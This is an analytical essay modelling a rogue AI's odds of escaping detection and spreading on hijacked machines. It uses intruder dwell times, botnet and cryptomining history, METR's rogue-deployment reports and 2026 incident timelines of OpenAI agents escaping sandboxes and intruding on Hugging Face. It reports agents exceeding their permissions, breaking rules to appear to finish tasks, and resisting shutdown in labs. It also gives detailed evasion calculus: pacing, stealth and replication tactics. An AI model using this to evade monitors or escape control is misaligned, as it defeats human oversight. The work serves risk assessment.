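BRICKSTORM, the backdoor that hides on network appliances, needs a different formula because its 393-day dwell time is a mean rather than a median. If the chance of detection stays constant over time, the share still hidden after T days is e^(−T/mean), where e is about 2.718. At s = 100, T is 103 days, so the share is e^(−103/393), or 77 percent. Treating 393 as a median would give 83 percent.

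| Dwell time | s = 1 (4 days) | s = 10 (13 days) | s = 100 (103 days) | s = 1,000 (1,003 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-day median (Sophos's cases without ransomware) | 63% | 22% | almost nil | almost nil |
| 14-day median (all Mandiant cases) | 82% | 53% | 0.6% | almost nil |
| 122-day median (spies, North Korean IT workers) | 98% | 93% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 393-day mean (BRICKSTORM) | 99% | 97% | 77% | 8% |

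Slowing down from s = 1 to s = 10 lowers the chance of finishing unnoticed by only five percentage points for an AI that hides like a spy, but by 29 points for one that hides like the typical intruder. At s = 100, the AI that hides like the typical intruder has almost no chance. The chance falls this steeply because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of getting through it.

An AI that stays hidden can still fail at its task. On the AI Security Institute's simulated network, the best model completed six runs in ten. At that rate, an AI at s = 10 facing a 14-day median would have about a 32 percent chance of both succeeding and staying unnoticed (0.53 × 0.6). Ord measures an agent's half-life in the time a human would need for the task rather than in clock time, so on that model slow hardware does not in itself make failure more likely, though each retry takes longer.

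An AI that is detected can still finish if it does so before defenders contain it. If containment takes c days, the AI has to avoid detection for only the first T − c days, so T − c replaces T in the formula. At s = 100, a one-day containment time makes almost no difference. The 64-day mean from IBM's survey would raise the chance of finishing from 0.6 percent to about one in seven, but only if the AI could keep working normally while defenders were removing it.

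### The break-even slowdown

The chance falls to one half when T equals the median. If the task has F days of fixed time and H days of thinking, that happens at

s = (m − F) ÷ H.

In the example, the break-even slowdown is 3 for a six-day median, 11 for a 14-day median and 119 for a 122-day median. If the chance of detection is constant and the mean dwell time is 393 days, the median is 272 days (393 × 0.693) and the break-even slowdown is 269.

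The chance of finishing unnoticed depends strongly on the hardware. If the median dwell time is 14 days, an AI on a graphics card that can hold its weights (s = 2) has a 78 percent chance, while one running from an ordinary computer's memory (s = 25) has a 25 percent chance. With a median of 122 days, the AI on the ordinary computer has an 85 percent chance. A model of several terabytes spread over more than 150 PCs, with s near 800, would have about a 1 percent chance even with the longer median.

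If an AI wants a 90 percent chance of finishing unnoticed instead of 50 percent, T can be at most 0.152 times the median. For a 122-day median, that is 18.5 days, which allows an s of about 15. For a 14-day median, it is 2.1 days, which is less than the three days of fixed time, so even an infinitely fast AI would have only an 86 percent chance of finishing unnoticed.

### Risk per day and risk per action

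The calculation so far assumes that the AI's chance of being detected depends only on how long it runs. But some alarms respond to what an intruder does, however long it takes. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, made a similar distinction for secret ways of breaking into a computer system. Persistence is the chance that such a method still works next year if its owner doesn't use it, and Stealth is the chance that it still works if its owner does. In one of their examples, Persistence is 0.8 and Stealth is 0.4, so a single use is as risky as about four years of waiting.

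For a hidden AI, let a be the rate of detection per day and b the rate per action. If it takes A actions to finish, then

chance of being unnoticed = e^(−(aT + bA)).

If time is the only risk, a is 0.693 divided by the median, or 0.0495 per day for a median of 14 days. This is slightly more than the daily chance of 4.8 percent because a is a continuous rate. A slowdown increases T and therefore aT, but leaves bA unchanged as long as the AI takes the same actions.

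The next table applies this to 650 actions, about as many as in the simulated takeover, using invented rates. On the first network, analysts regularly search for intruders, but few individual actions look suspicious. On the second, hardly anybody searches, but software checks every action, and about one in 500 leads to discovery.

| Network | a | b | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
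| Frequent searches, few alarms | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 78% | 52% | 0.9% |
| Few searches, sensitive alarms | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 27% | 26% | 21% |

Slowness ruins the AI's chances on the network with frequent searches but hardly affects them on the network with sensitive alarms. A fast AI would do better on the first network than on the second, and a slow AI would do worse. Axelrod and Iliev stress that Stealth and Persistence both depend on the target's vigilance, so a and b depend on the network as much as on the intruder.

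Recent tests give some idea of b. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarises 338 million simulated attacks that the security company Picus ran against its customers' defences in the first half of 2026. The defences logged 58 percent of the attacks but raised an alert for only 14 percent. If each of the 32 steps in the simulated takeover independently had a 14 percent chance of raising an alert, the AI would have less than a 1 percent chance of raising no alerts. But if only one alert in ten led to the AI's discovery, the risk per step would be 1.4 percent and the AI would have a 64 percent chance of finishing undiscovered. So b depends as much on how people handle alerts as on the software.

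Applying the 14 percent to all 650 actions would be wrong, and would leave the AI no realistic chance at any speed. Many actions repeat earlier ones, and a detection rule that misses an action once will probably miss it again. The risk also varies by type of action. In the Picus tests, defences blocked about 90 percent of attempts to reach other machines by one common method, but only about 10 percent of attempts to explore a system and collect data.

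A scheduled check can be equally likely to catch a fast intruder and a slow one. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) proposes auditing a central registry of AI agents by sending it test requests and checking the answers. This audit catches only misbehaviour that happens during the test. If a slow AI faces 25 times as many spot checks but is active for a twenty-fifth as much of the time, the two effects cancel out. A review of stored logs, by contrast, can find what the AI did last week.

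### When slowness helps

Alarms that respond to the pace of activity can favour a slow AI. Suppose the daily risk from such alarms rises with the square of the number of actions per day. Spreading the same actions over twice as many days then cuts the daily risk to a quarter and the total risk to a half. If this total risk is 1.5 at native speed and a is 0.0025, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 22 percent at s = 1 to 61 percent at s = 10 and 73 percent at s = 100. It falls to 8 percent at s = 1,000, when the risk from nearly three years of waiting outweighs the benefit of acting more slowly.

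It is unclear how closely real alarms resemble this example. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) measured alerts and login attempts in 30-second intervals on a digital replica of a network. The counts with and without an intruder mostly overlapped, although high counts were more common during intrusions. An alarm set high enough to ignore normal activity would therefore miss even a fast intrusion in most intervals, so an AI would gain less by running slowly.

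A fast AI can also wait between actions, so it can gain any benefit of a low pace that a slow AI has. Slowness forced on an AI by its hardware is therefore an advantage only over a fast AI that paces itself badly. The three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* doubted that timing would reliably reveal a rogue AI, and one expected such an AI to imitate human working hours.

### How much the answer changes

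The next table returns to the model in which only time matters and changes one input at a time, with s fixed at 100.

| Change to the example | 14-day median | 122-day median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 56% |
| A tenth of the thinking time | 53% | 93% |
| Ten times the thinking time | almost nil | 0.3% |
| A tenth of the fixed time | 0.7% | 57% |
| Ten times the fixed time | 0.2% | 48% |
| Defenders improve at their long-term pace | 0.5% | 55% |
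| Detection rate doubles every 30 days | almost nil | 9% |

Thinking time affects the result most. It enters the formula only as s × H, so a tenfold error in thinking time has the same effect as a tenfold error in the slowdown. Fixed time has little effect at s = 100, but it would matter at native speed.

A tenfold change in the median dwell time would change the odds about as much as a tenfold change in thinking time, because thinking takes up almost all of T. But the plausible medians, from six to 122 days, span a factor of only 20, while the operations considered earlier range from 20 to 10,000 hours of expert work, a factor of 500. For a task of known size, the biggest uncertainty is which kind of intruder the AI resembles.

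Improving defences matter little unless the improvement is rapid. Despite its recent rise, the median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025, which corresponds to a detection rate rising by about 27 percent a year. If the rate starts at a and grows continuously at a rate g per day, the total risk is

a × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

instead of aT. At the long-term pace, this barely changes the odds over 103 days. A search that intensifies quickly, for instance because a developer has announced that a model is missing, is much more dangerous. If the detection rate doubles every 30 days, g is 0.0231, and the chance for an AI that hides like a spy falls from 56 to 9 percent. At s = 10 it would still be 92 percent, because the AI finishes before the search has grown much.

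### Dropping the constant chance

A constant chance of detection describes long intrusions badly, as the dwell times for 2025 show. According to Mandiant, defenders found 41.5 percent of intrusions within a week, another 20.1 percent within 30 days and another 26.7 percent within six months. The other 11.6 percent lasted longer, and 6 percent of all intrusions lasted more than a year. With a constant chance and a 14-day median, only about one intrusion in 8,000 would last six months.

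The table compares four ways of describing intruders with a median dwell time of 14 days. In the mixed group, used earlier, three quarters of intruders are easy to find and a quarter are as hard to find as spies. The row for actual dwell times assumes a steady rate of detection between the published points.

| Assumption | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant chance for everyone | 82% | 53% | 0.6% | almost nil |
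| Mixed group, easy and hard to find | 81% | 52% | 14% | 0.08% |
| Actual dwell times in 2025 | 74% | 51% | 22% | 1% |
| Suspicion builds in two stages | 92% | 54% | 0.006% | almost nil |

At s = 10 the assumptions give similar chances, because the task takes about as long as the median dwell time. At s = 100, when the task takes 103 days, their results differ by a factor of several thousand. Based on the actual dwell times, an AI drawn at random from Mandiant's intruders would have about a 22 percent chance of lasting that long, far higher than the constant-chance formula gives and higher than even the mixed group gives. But most intruders who last 103 days are probably skilled or well placed, so an AI without those advantages should expect much worse odds.

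The two-stage row shows the opposite possibility, that the risk of detection rises the longer an intruder stays. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models insider detection as a series of stages, with suspicion growing before anyone reaches a conclusion. In the simplified version used here, defenders first become suspicious and then confirm the intrusion, and each stage takes the same average time. New intruders are relatively safe because nobody suspects them yet. A rising risk would favour fast AIs even more than a constant risk does.

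Dwell times alone cannot show which description fits an individual intruder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that fail at tasks. The same overall curve can come from individual risks that stay constant, fall or even rise.

Detections may also come in bursts. Harang and Kott (2017), in *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process*, found strong clustering in the detection records of several large organisations. Regular clusters would make little difference. If all the risk fell on every tenth day, the AI's chance against a 14-day median would rise from 82 to 84 percent at s = 1 and stay at 0.6 percent at s = 100. Quiet periods lasting months would help a slow AI more, if it arrived at the start of one.

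### Common errors

The chance of finishing unnoticed falls gradually as a task gets longer, although people often treat the median dwell time as a deadline. If the daily chance of detection is constant and the median is 14 days, an AI that needs 13 days has a 53 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one that needs 15 days has a 48 percent chance. An AI that is still hidden on day 14 has a 50 percent chance of staying hidden for the next 14 days, the same as it had at the start.

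Another error is to apply the slowdown to the whole task, as the formula in *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* does by dividing all the work by the AI's speed. In the example, this would change the estimate from 3 + s days to 4s days. At s = 100, the estimated time would rise from 103 days to 400, and the estimated chance of finishing unnoticed against a 122-day median would fall from 56 percent to 10 percent.

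Ransomware figures are misleading for an intruder that wants to stay hidden, because many ransomware crews announce themselves. The median dwell time for ransomware cases in 2025 was nine days, but it was five where the attackers announced themselves and 12 where the organisation found them. Using the same method as for the actual dwell times above, about 9 percent of ransomware intrusions lasted at least 103 days, compared with 23 percent of other intrusions. Using the ransomware cases would therefore understate a quiet AI's chance of finishing unnoticed at s = 100 by more than half.

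## Whether a slow AI could spread faster than it is removed

An AI with a single task, such as copying a set of files, only has to stay unnoticed until it finishes. Spreading to more machines is harder because it has no end point, and the number of machines the AI controls falls whenever defenders remove them faster than it gains new ones.

### The simplest model of growth

Suppose each machine's share of the AI needs d days of native-speed thinking to gain another machine. At a slowdown of s this takes s × d days, so each machine gains 1/(s × d) machines per day. If defenders remove machines at a rate of r per day, the total grows only if

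1/(s × d) > r.

Suppose an AI at normal speed needs one day on each machine to compromise another (d = 1), and it runs 10 times slower than that (s = 10). Each machine then adds 0.1 machines a day. With a median dwell time of 14 days, defenders remove about 5 percent of the machines each day (r = 0.0495), so the total still grows by about 5 percent a day. The total stops growing at a slowdown of 1/(r × d), which is 20 for a 14-day median and 176 for a 122-day median. The table shows how quickly the total doubles or halves when d = 1.

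| Slowdown factor | 6-day median | 14-day median | 122-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | Doubles in 1.8 days | Doubles in 1.5 days | Doubles in 1.4 days |
| s = 10 | Halves in 45 days | Doubles in 14 days | Doubles in 7 days |
| s = 25 | Halves in 9 days | Halves in 73 days | Doubles in 20 days |
| s = 100 | Halves in 7 days | Halves in 18 days | Doubles in 160 days |

These figures count a machine as lost on the day somebody notices the AI on it. Slow containment would lower r and help the AI.

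Dividing the daily gain by the daily loss gives the average number of machines that each machine gains before defenders remove it. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026), a mathematical model of malware spreading through a network, takes this "reproduction number" from the study of epidemics. Malware spreads if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. At s = 100 with a 122-day median, the number is 1.76.

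Even then, bad luck can end the expansion early. If defenders find each machine independently, an AI that starts on one machine has a 57 percent chance of dying out, compared with less than 1 percent for one that starts on ten.

The value of d is a guess, and it matters as much as s. Taking over the AI Security Institute's simulated network of roughly 20 machines needed an estimated 1.3 hours of native-speed thinking, or about four minutes per machine. At that rate, even a very slow AI would outpace removal. But nobody was defending that network, and few office computers could hold a large model. If only one machine in a hundred were suitable, the AI would need 6.5 hours of thinking for each useful machine (d = 0.27), not counting failed attempts.

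A model spread over several machines is at a further disadvantage, because s must then be calculated from each machine's share of the output. If twenty machines together produce one token per second, each contributes a twentieth of a token per second, so s is 2,000 and the group shrinks even with a 122-day median dwell time. If the same machines could work on 100 lines of thought at once, each would contribute five tokens per second, and s would be 20, just fast enough for the group to keep its size with a 14-day median.

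### Shared weaknesses and better hardware

The model assumes that defenders find machines one at a time, but one discovery can expose many. An antivirus company that identifies a piece of malware can send every customer a signature, a description that lets its software recognise other copies. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (Levy, 2019) fitted epidemic models to a year of data from a major antivirus company. Once a signature went out, removal was quick and took about the same time however many computers were infected, as long as the malware had reached less than about 60 percent of the computers it could infect. Above that level, removal took roughly three times as long.

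A hidden AI would be far below 60 percent, so it could not protect itself by growing. Slow growth also gives defenders more chances to find the copy that exposes the rest. Suppose one discovery in a hundred leads to a signature that removes the whole group. If the group grows from 100 machines to 200 against a median dwell time of 122 days, then at s = 10 it loses about six machines and has a 94 percent chance of avoiding a discovery that removes the whole group. At s = 100, it loses about 132 machines and has a 27 percent chance.

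The AI could split itself into groups with nothing in common, but each group would then be more likely to die out by chance, and the groups could share less of their work.

The AI would spread faster on better hardware. A graphics card that can hold the weights brings s down to about 2, so a machine with one gains another machine every two days instead of every hundred. If one in ten of the machines gained had such a card and the rest stayed at s = 100, the group would double every 13 days with a median dwell time of 122 days. With a 14-day median, it would still double every 73 days. The few machines with these cards would gain most of the new ones, so defenders could stop the growth by finding them.

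### From replication to robust deployment

In its 2024 "Rogue Replication Threat Model", METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of AI agents. However, it gave the threat a lower priority than other threats.

A later paper, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes four levels of independence through which an agent might reach that point. At the first, the agent depends on a human sponsor's accounts and computers, and the sponsor can switch it off. At the second, it earns enough to pay its own costs but still runs on one host that somebody can shut down. At the third, it copies itself to new hosts and survives the loss of any one of them. At the fourth, it also changes its own methods as conditions change. To meet the paper's test for the third level, agents must start new copies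 faster than others take them down. This is the same condition as in the growth model, and it has the same weakness when one discovery exposes many copies.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites the AI Security Institute's finding that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, although no model tried to replicate unprompted. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. According to the report, models had been observed resisting shutdown only in certain laboratory settings.

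METR then examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

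The METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video essay about METR's findings, Rein thought a misaligned model could get away with individual actions. But it would have to take many to achieve anything meaningful, and he expected the company to catch it within a few days or at most weeks. The company could then find and reverse most of what the model had done.

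These agents ran on data-centre hardware, so something other than slowness limited them. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. An escaped copy on hijacked machines would no longer be recorded in the company's logs, but it would have the same poor judgement and run more slowly.

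The findings cover a few weeks in early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR also let companies withdraw silently before publication, so an unfavourable result could have gone unreported. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The agents it studied broke rules mainly to complete a task or to appear to have completed it.

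### Competition for computing power

An AI that can pay for data-centre hardware is no longer slow, so its prospects depend partly on whether it can earn money. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running it for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the agent's earnings for other expenses. If all the agent's work were thinking, an AI doing the same work at s = 100 would earn about $2 a week, enough to rent that model for two hours.

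Most attempts by AI agents to earn money have gone worse. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs. One leading agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Qu and colleagues.

A commenter in an online forum argues that competition will keep rogue AIs small. Running a large model is expensive without economies of scale, and the best models keep getting bigger. A rogue AI would have to compete for hardware with companies, criminals and governments that can all use stronger models. As a comparison, the commenter says that anyone who had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, but a business built on it today would quickly lose to rivals with current models.

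Another commenter replies that this argument relies on models not becoming cheaper to run, and that an AI could write self-spreading malware to do much of the work. The first commenter answers that what matters is the gap in ability, which cheaper computing would not close because the rogue AI's rivals would benefit from it too.

In a separate discussion, a sceptic argues that rogue AIs are easier to detect when more of them are working, and that authorities could stop them from paying for computing power more easily than they could stop the crimes that fund it. A commenter replies that roughly human-level AIs might be hard to eliminate even with a concerted effort, because so many powerful graphics cards are already in circulation and some rental companies do so little checking. The commenter accepts, however, that the world could shut these AIs out of most of the supply.

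The argument from competition is strongest for an AI that has to earn its computing power. It is weaker for an AI that steals computing power from forgotten servers, because it doesn't have to outbid anyone for them, although criminals want such machines too. The argument also concerns how large a rogue AI could become, whereas the reply in the second discussion is mostly about whether defenders could remove every copy. Both could be right, in which case a small population of copies would survive but never have much effect.

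### Whether waiting helps

An AI that cannot grow might wait for better conditions, but it could be detected on any day, even if it does nothing. With a median dwell time of 122 days, a single copy has a 13 percent chance of lasting a year. With BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days, the chance is about 40 percent.

Defenders also improve in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. If that continued, defenders' agents would handle tasks about 11 times as long after two years, while the hidden model would have the abilities it started with. As computing costs fall, it could hand work to newer, smaller models, but defenders can run the same models at full speed.

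A slowly growing group has a similar problem. At s = 100 with a 122-day median, it gains 1 percent a day and loses 0.57 percent. If the detection rate rises by 27 percent a year, as it has since 2011, losses equal gains after about 2.3 years. By then the group is about seven times its original size, and it shrinks afterward. It could keep growing only if the speed of the machines it took over rose by more than 27 percent a year. If a developer's search doubles the detection rate every 30 days, the growth stops in less than a month.

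Waiting therefore favours defenders in most cases. The exception is an AI that nobody is looking for, on machines that nobody checks.

### What botnets show

People have run hidden software on other people's computers for decades. Some botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one operator's control, have lasted many years.

| Botnet | Active | Size | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
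| Sality | 2003 to August 2026 | More than 11 million machines over its lifetime, over 15,000 at the end | Authorities and security companies cut the machines off from the operator |
| Qakbot | About 2007 to August 2023 | More than 700,000 machines | A multinational police operation |
| Ebury | From 2009 | About 400,000 servers over its lifetime, over 100,000 in late 2023 | Still active in late 2023 |
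| Aisuru | Late 2024 to March 2026 | More than three million devices, together with three other botnets | Authorities seized domains and servers |

The Sality botnet survived for 23 years while losing nearly every machine it infected. The owners of infected computers were typically unaware of it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. CyberScoop attributes the botnet's long life to its lack of a central server, since the machines passed commands to one another. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that investigators eventually used this design to disrupt it. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the number of infected machines at the time of the disruption at just over 15,000, or about one in 700 of all those Sality had ever infected.

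Ebury, a botnet of infected Linux servers, grew despite its losses. It had 25,000 machines when researchers uncovered it in 2014, and it survived a takedown attempt and the conviction of one of the people behind it, according to SecurityWeek's *400,000 Linux Servers Hit by Ebury Botnet*. By the end of 2023 it had about 100,000, which means it doubled roughly every five years. In the growth model, an AI at s = 100 that hides like a spy doubles every 160 days, about 11 times as fast as Ebury, which experienced criminals ran at full speed. Ebury's operators may not have wanted to grow faster, but the comparison suggests that the model overestimates growth over long periods.

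The security company ESET found that Ebury gained many of its servers in batches, in some cases tens of thousands at once. The operators broke into a hosting company and then infected all the servers it rented out. When ESET rented a server from one of these companies as an experiment, the malware appeared on it within seven days. By breaking into one hosting company, a slow AI could gain thousands of machines with the amount of thinking that it needs to gain one in the model.

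Noisy botnets don't last as long. Criminals used Aisuru and three related botnets to flood websites with traffic, in some cases at record-breaking rates of about 30 terabits per second. Krebs on Security (2026) dates one of them, Kimwolf, to October 2025. In January 2026, a security company published the flaw Kimwolf used to spread, which slowed it somewhat, and authorities acted against all four botnets in March. The infected devices were mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). These have far too little memory for a large language model, so even three million of them would be of little use for running one.

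Takedowns also work best when they hit every part of a botnet at once. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation cut all four channels that the Glassworm botnet's operators used to send commands, in May 2026. Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023) lists authorities from five countries in the takedown of another botnet. Cutting command channels would stop a rogue AI's copies from coordinating, but it would not shut them down if each copy ran its own weights.

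People write about botnets that grew large or lasted long, so these examples are not a random sample. Most also needed far fewer resources from each machine than a language model would.

### Covert cryptocurrency mining

Criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency use computers more as a rogue AI would. Miners do calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins, and this keeps the processor busy for as long as the mining runs. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, grouped malware samples from 2007 to 2019 into campaigns, including 2,235 that mined the currency Monero. Their figures for campaigns of different sizes, added together, show that about 63 percent were active for less than a year, 30 percent for one year and 6 percent for two years or more. Eight of the 15 highest-earning campaigns lasted four years.

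Most of these campaigns ended without anyone finding the infected computers. Monero changed its mining algorithm three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and after each change criminals had to update their software on every machine. About 72 percent of the campaigns did not continue past the first change, and fewer than 4 percent continued past the third. Some had probably ended for other reasons, and others may have been slow to update. An AI running its own weights would not depend on an outside service like this unless it needed one for money or communication.

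Larger mining botnets also faced more risk. Miners usually work through pools, which combine the work of many computers and share the rewards, and pools ban accounts that look like botnets. Criminals on underground forums told each other that fewer than 2,000 machines was a good compromise between income and how long the botnet lasted. If larger groups generally attract more attention, r rises as an AI expands, and growth stops earlier than the model implies.

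### The traces of heavy computing

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil note that mining slows a computer down, wears out its hardware and raises the electricity bill. A language model would leave similar traces. If it made a hijacked computer draw an extra 200 watts around the clock, it would use 144 kilowatt-hours a month, which a household might notice but a large office probably would not. The model could draw less extra power than mining does, because the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. But the weights have to stay in memory, so the owner's programs would have less room and run poorly.

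Copying the model to another machine also creates network traffic. Each copy of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits requires transferring 404 GB, which would take nine hours at 100 megabits per second. A defender who records how much data each machine normally sends and receives could spot the transfer even without knowing what the data was.

A model spread over several machines also produces network traffic whenever it runs. If each machine sends 32 kilobytes to the next for every token, then at one token per second it sends about 2.8 GB a day, roughly as much as a few hours of video. If the machines work on 100 sequences at once, each at that speed, every machine sends about 280 GB a day, which would be very unusual for an office computer. The parallel work that might let a slow group grow would therefore make it much easier to notice.

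On rented hardware, the evidence of a rogue AI is in the provider's records. 80,000 Hours says that a rogue deployment inside an AI company would have to get past cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, among other things. If somebody became suspicious, all of those records would have to be consistent with one another. *Signals in the Noise* adds unusual purchases of computing power to the list.

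Outsiders can see much less. *Signals in the Noise* rates the chance of spotting unexpected connections or copying between computers as low for someone using public information but high for a regulator with access to private records. An AI also leaves less visible evidence as it moves from the cloud to local machines, where the person paying for the electricity may not know about rogue AI. The cloud companies that hold the best records are generally not the organisations that now monitor AI systems for safety.

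## How long real AI agents have gone unnoticed

The odds given so far are based on how long human intruders stay hidden. Several intrusions by AI agents now have dated records too, most from the summer of 2026. In the best-documented cases, the agents ran at full speed on proper hardware, so the records are direct evidence of how long defenders took to notice AI agents, but only indirect evidence of how long they would take to notice a slow one.

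News reports often give one "detection" date for an incident that had several. The first sign is when a person notices something odd or a monitoring tool flags it. Recognition, which can come weeks later, is when somebody understands that agents are acting without permission. Containment follows, then notice to the people affected. Dates in the table are in 2026 unless marked, and a dash means a date is missing or does not apply.

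| Case | Start | First sign | Recognition | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, first round | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 July | 5 July | 6 July (the software's maker) |
| OpenAI's systems, second round | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July | 19 to 29 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) |
| Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | By 13 July | 13 July | 13 July | 16 July (public notice) |
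| Australian Medicare portal | June | – | By September | – | September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | – | About two months later | – | About two months later |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | – | Mid-September 2025 | Within ten days | Within ten days | Within ten days |

### OpenAI's agents, May to early July

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents fetched software from a shared package server running Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first improvised message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and similarly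 puts the note "a few days" after 8 May. Stray activity began before that message, since OpenAI also lists a file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April.

By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

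On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning of the internal network, so the alert does not necessarily mark when OpenAI detected the takeover. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

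Responders did not understand how serious the compromise was until 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the package server. The outage began late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States. While restoring the server, they found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials the same day.

Several different dwell times could therefore be reported for these agents, depending on the start and end dates chosen. Staff first saw the messages after two weeks, but recognised the compromise 54 days after the first message. An alert came within a day of the server takeover, and staff recognised the compromise nine days after the takeover.

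The 27 June decision is easier to understand given that OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, so signs of an attack had an innocent explanation. Scanning by an unknown program on an ordinary company's network would not have one, although scanning by the company's own agent might.

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server came online, and by that afternoon they had a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first message board when they restarted the tests.

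### A weekend at Hugging Face

Three days later, agents from these tests entered the live systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

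That is four and a half days, but the agents spent roughly the first two preparing elsewhere, mainly on a machine that another company's customer had left open. OpenAI's event table shows them first extracting data from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, at 04:38 on 11 July. The last recovered action came 57.6 hours later. This agrees with Hugging Face's figure of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The shorter period is the right one to compare with a human intruder's dwell time.

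The agents had their first production credentials within 26 minutes of getting inside, and they ran their first command on a production machine at 16:07. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that at 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to having administrator and machine-level control across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

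The noze summary also gives the number of actions per day:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

These add up to 17,613, the total given in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the attack. About two thirds of the actions took place on the weekend.

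Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on the Monday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts, and in particular to the way it linked separate signals. But noze reports that several layers of the company's defences had produced signals during the attack, and that nobody had connected them or raised the alerts' priority in time. Both accounts can be true if the model linked the signals late, or linked them and then had to wait for a person.

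Hugging Face's list of improvements includes making sure that a serious signal pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests that serious alerts did not reliably reach anyone at weekends, although the company does not say so directly. According to SANS, the response was also delayed because the agents' early probing appeared as separate low-confidence events, each too minor to escalate. A responder who isolated the first machine within six hours of the first command would have acted before the agents obtained the credential for several clusters.

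Commercial AI models also delayed the investigation by refusing to analyse the attackers' commands, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines, which let it do in hours what would usually take days. According to SANS, Hugging Face also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not distinguish leftover test code from genuine malware.

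### The developer finds out last

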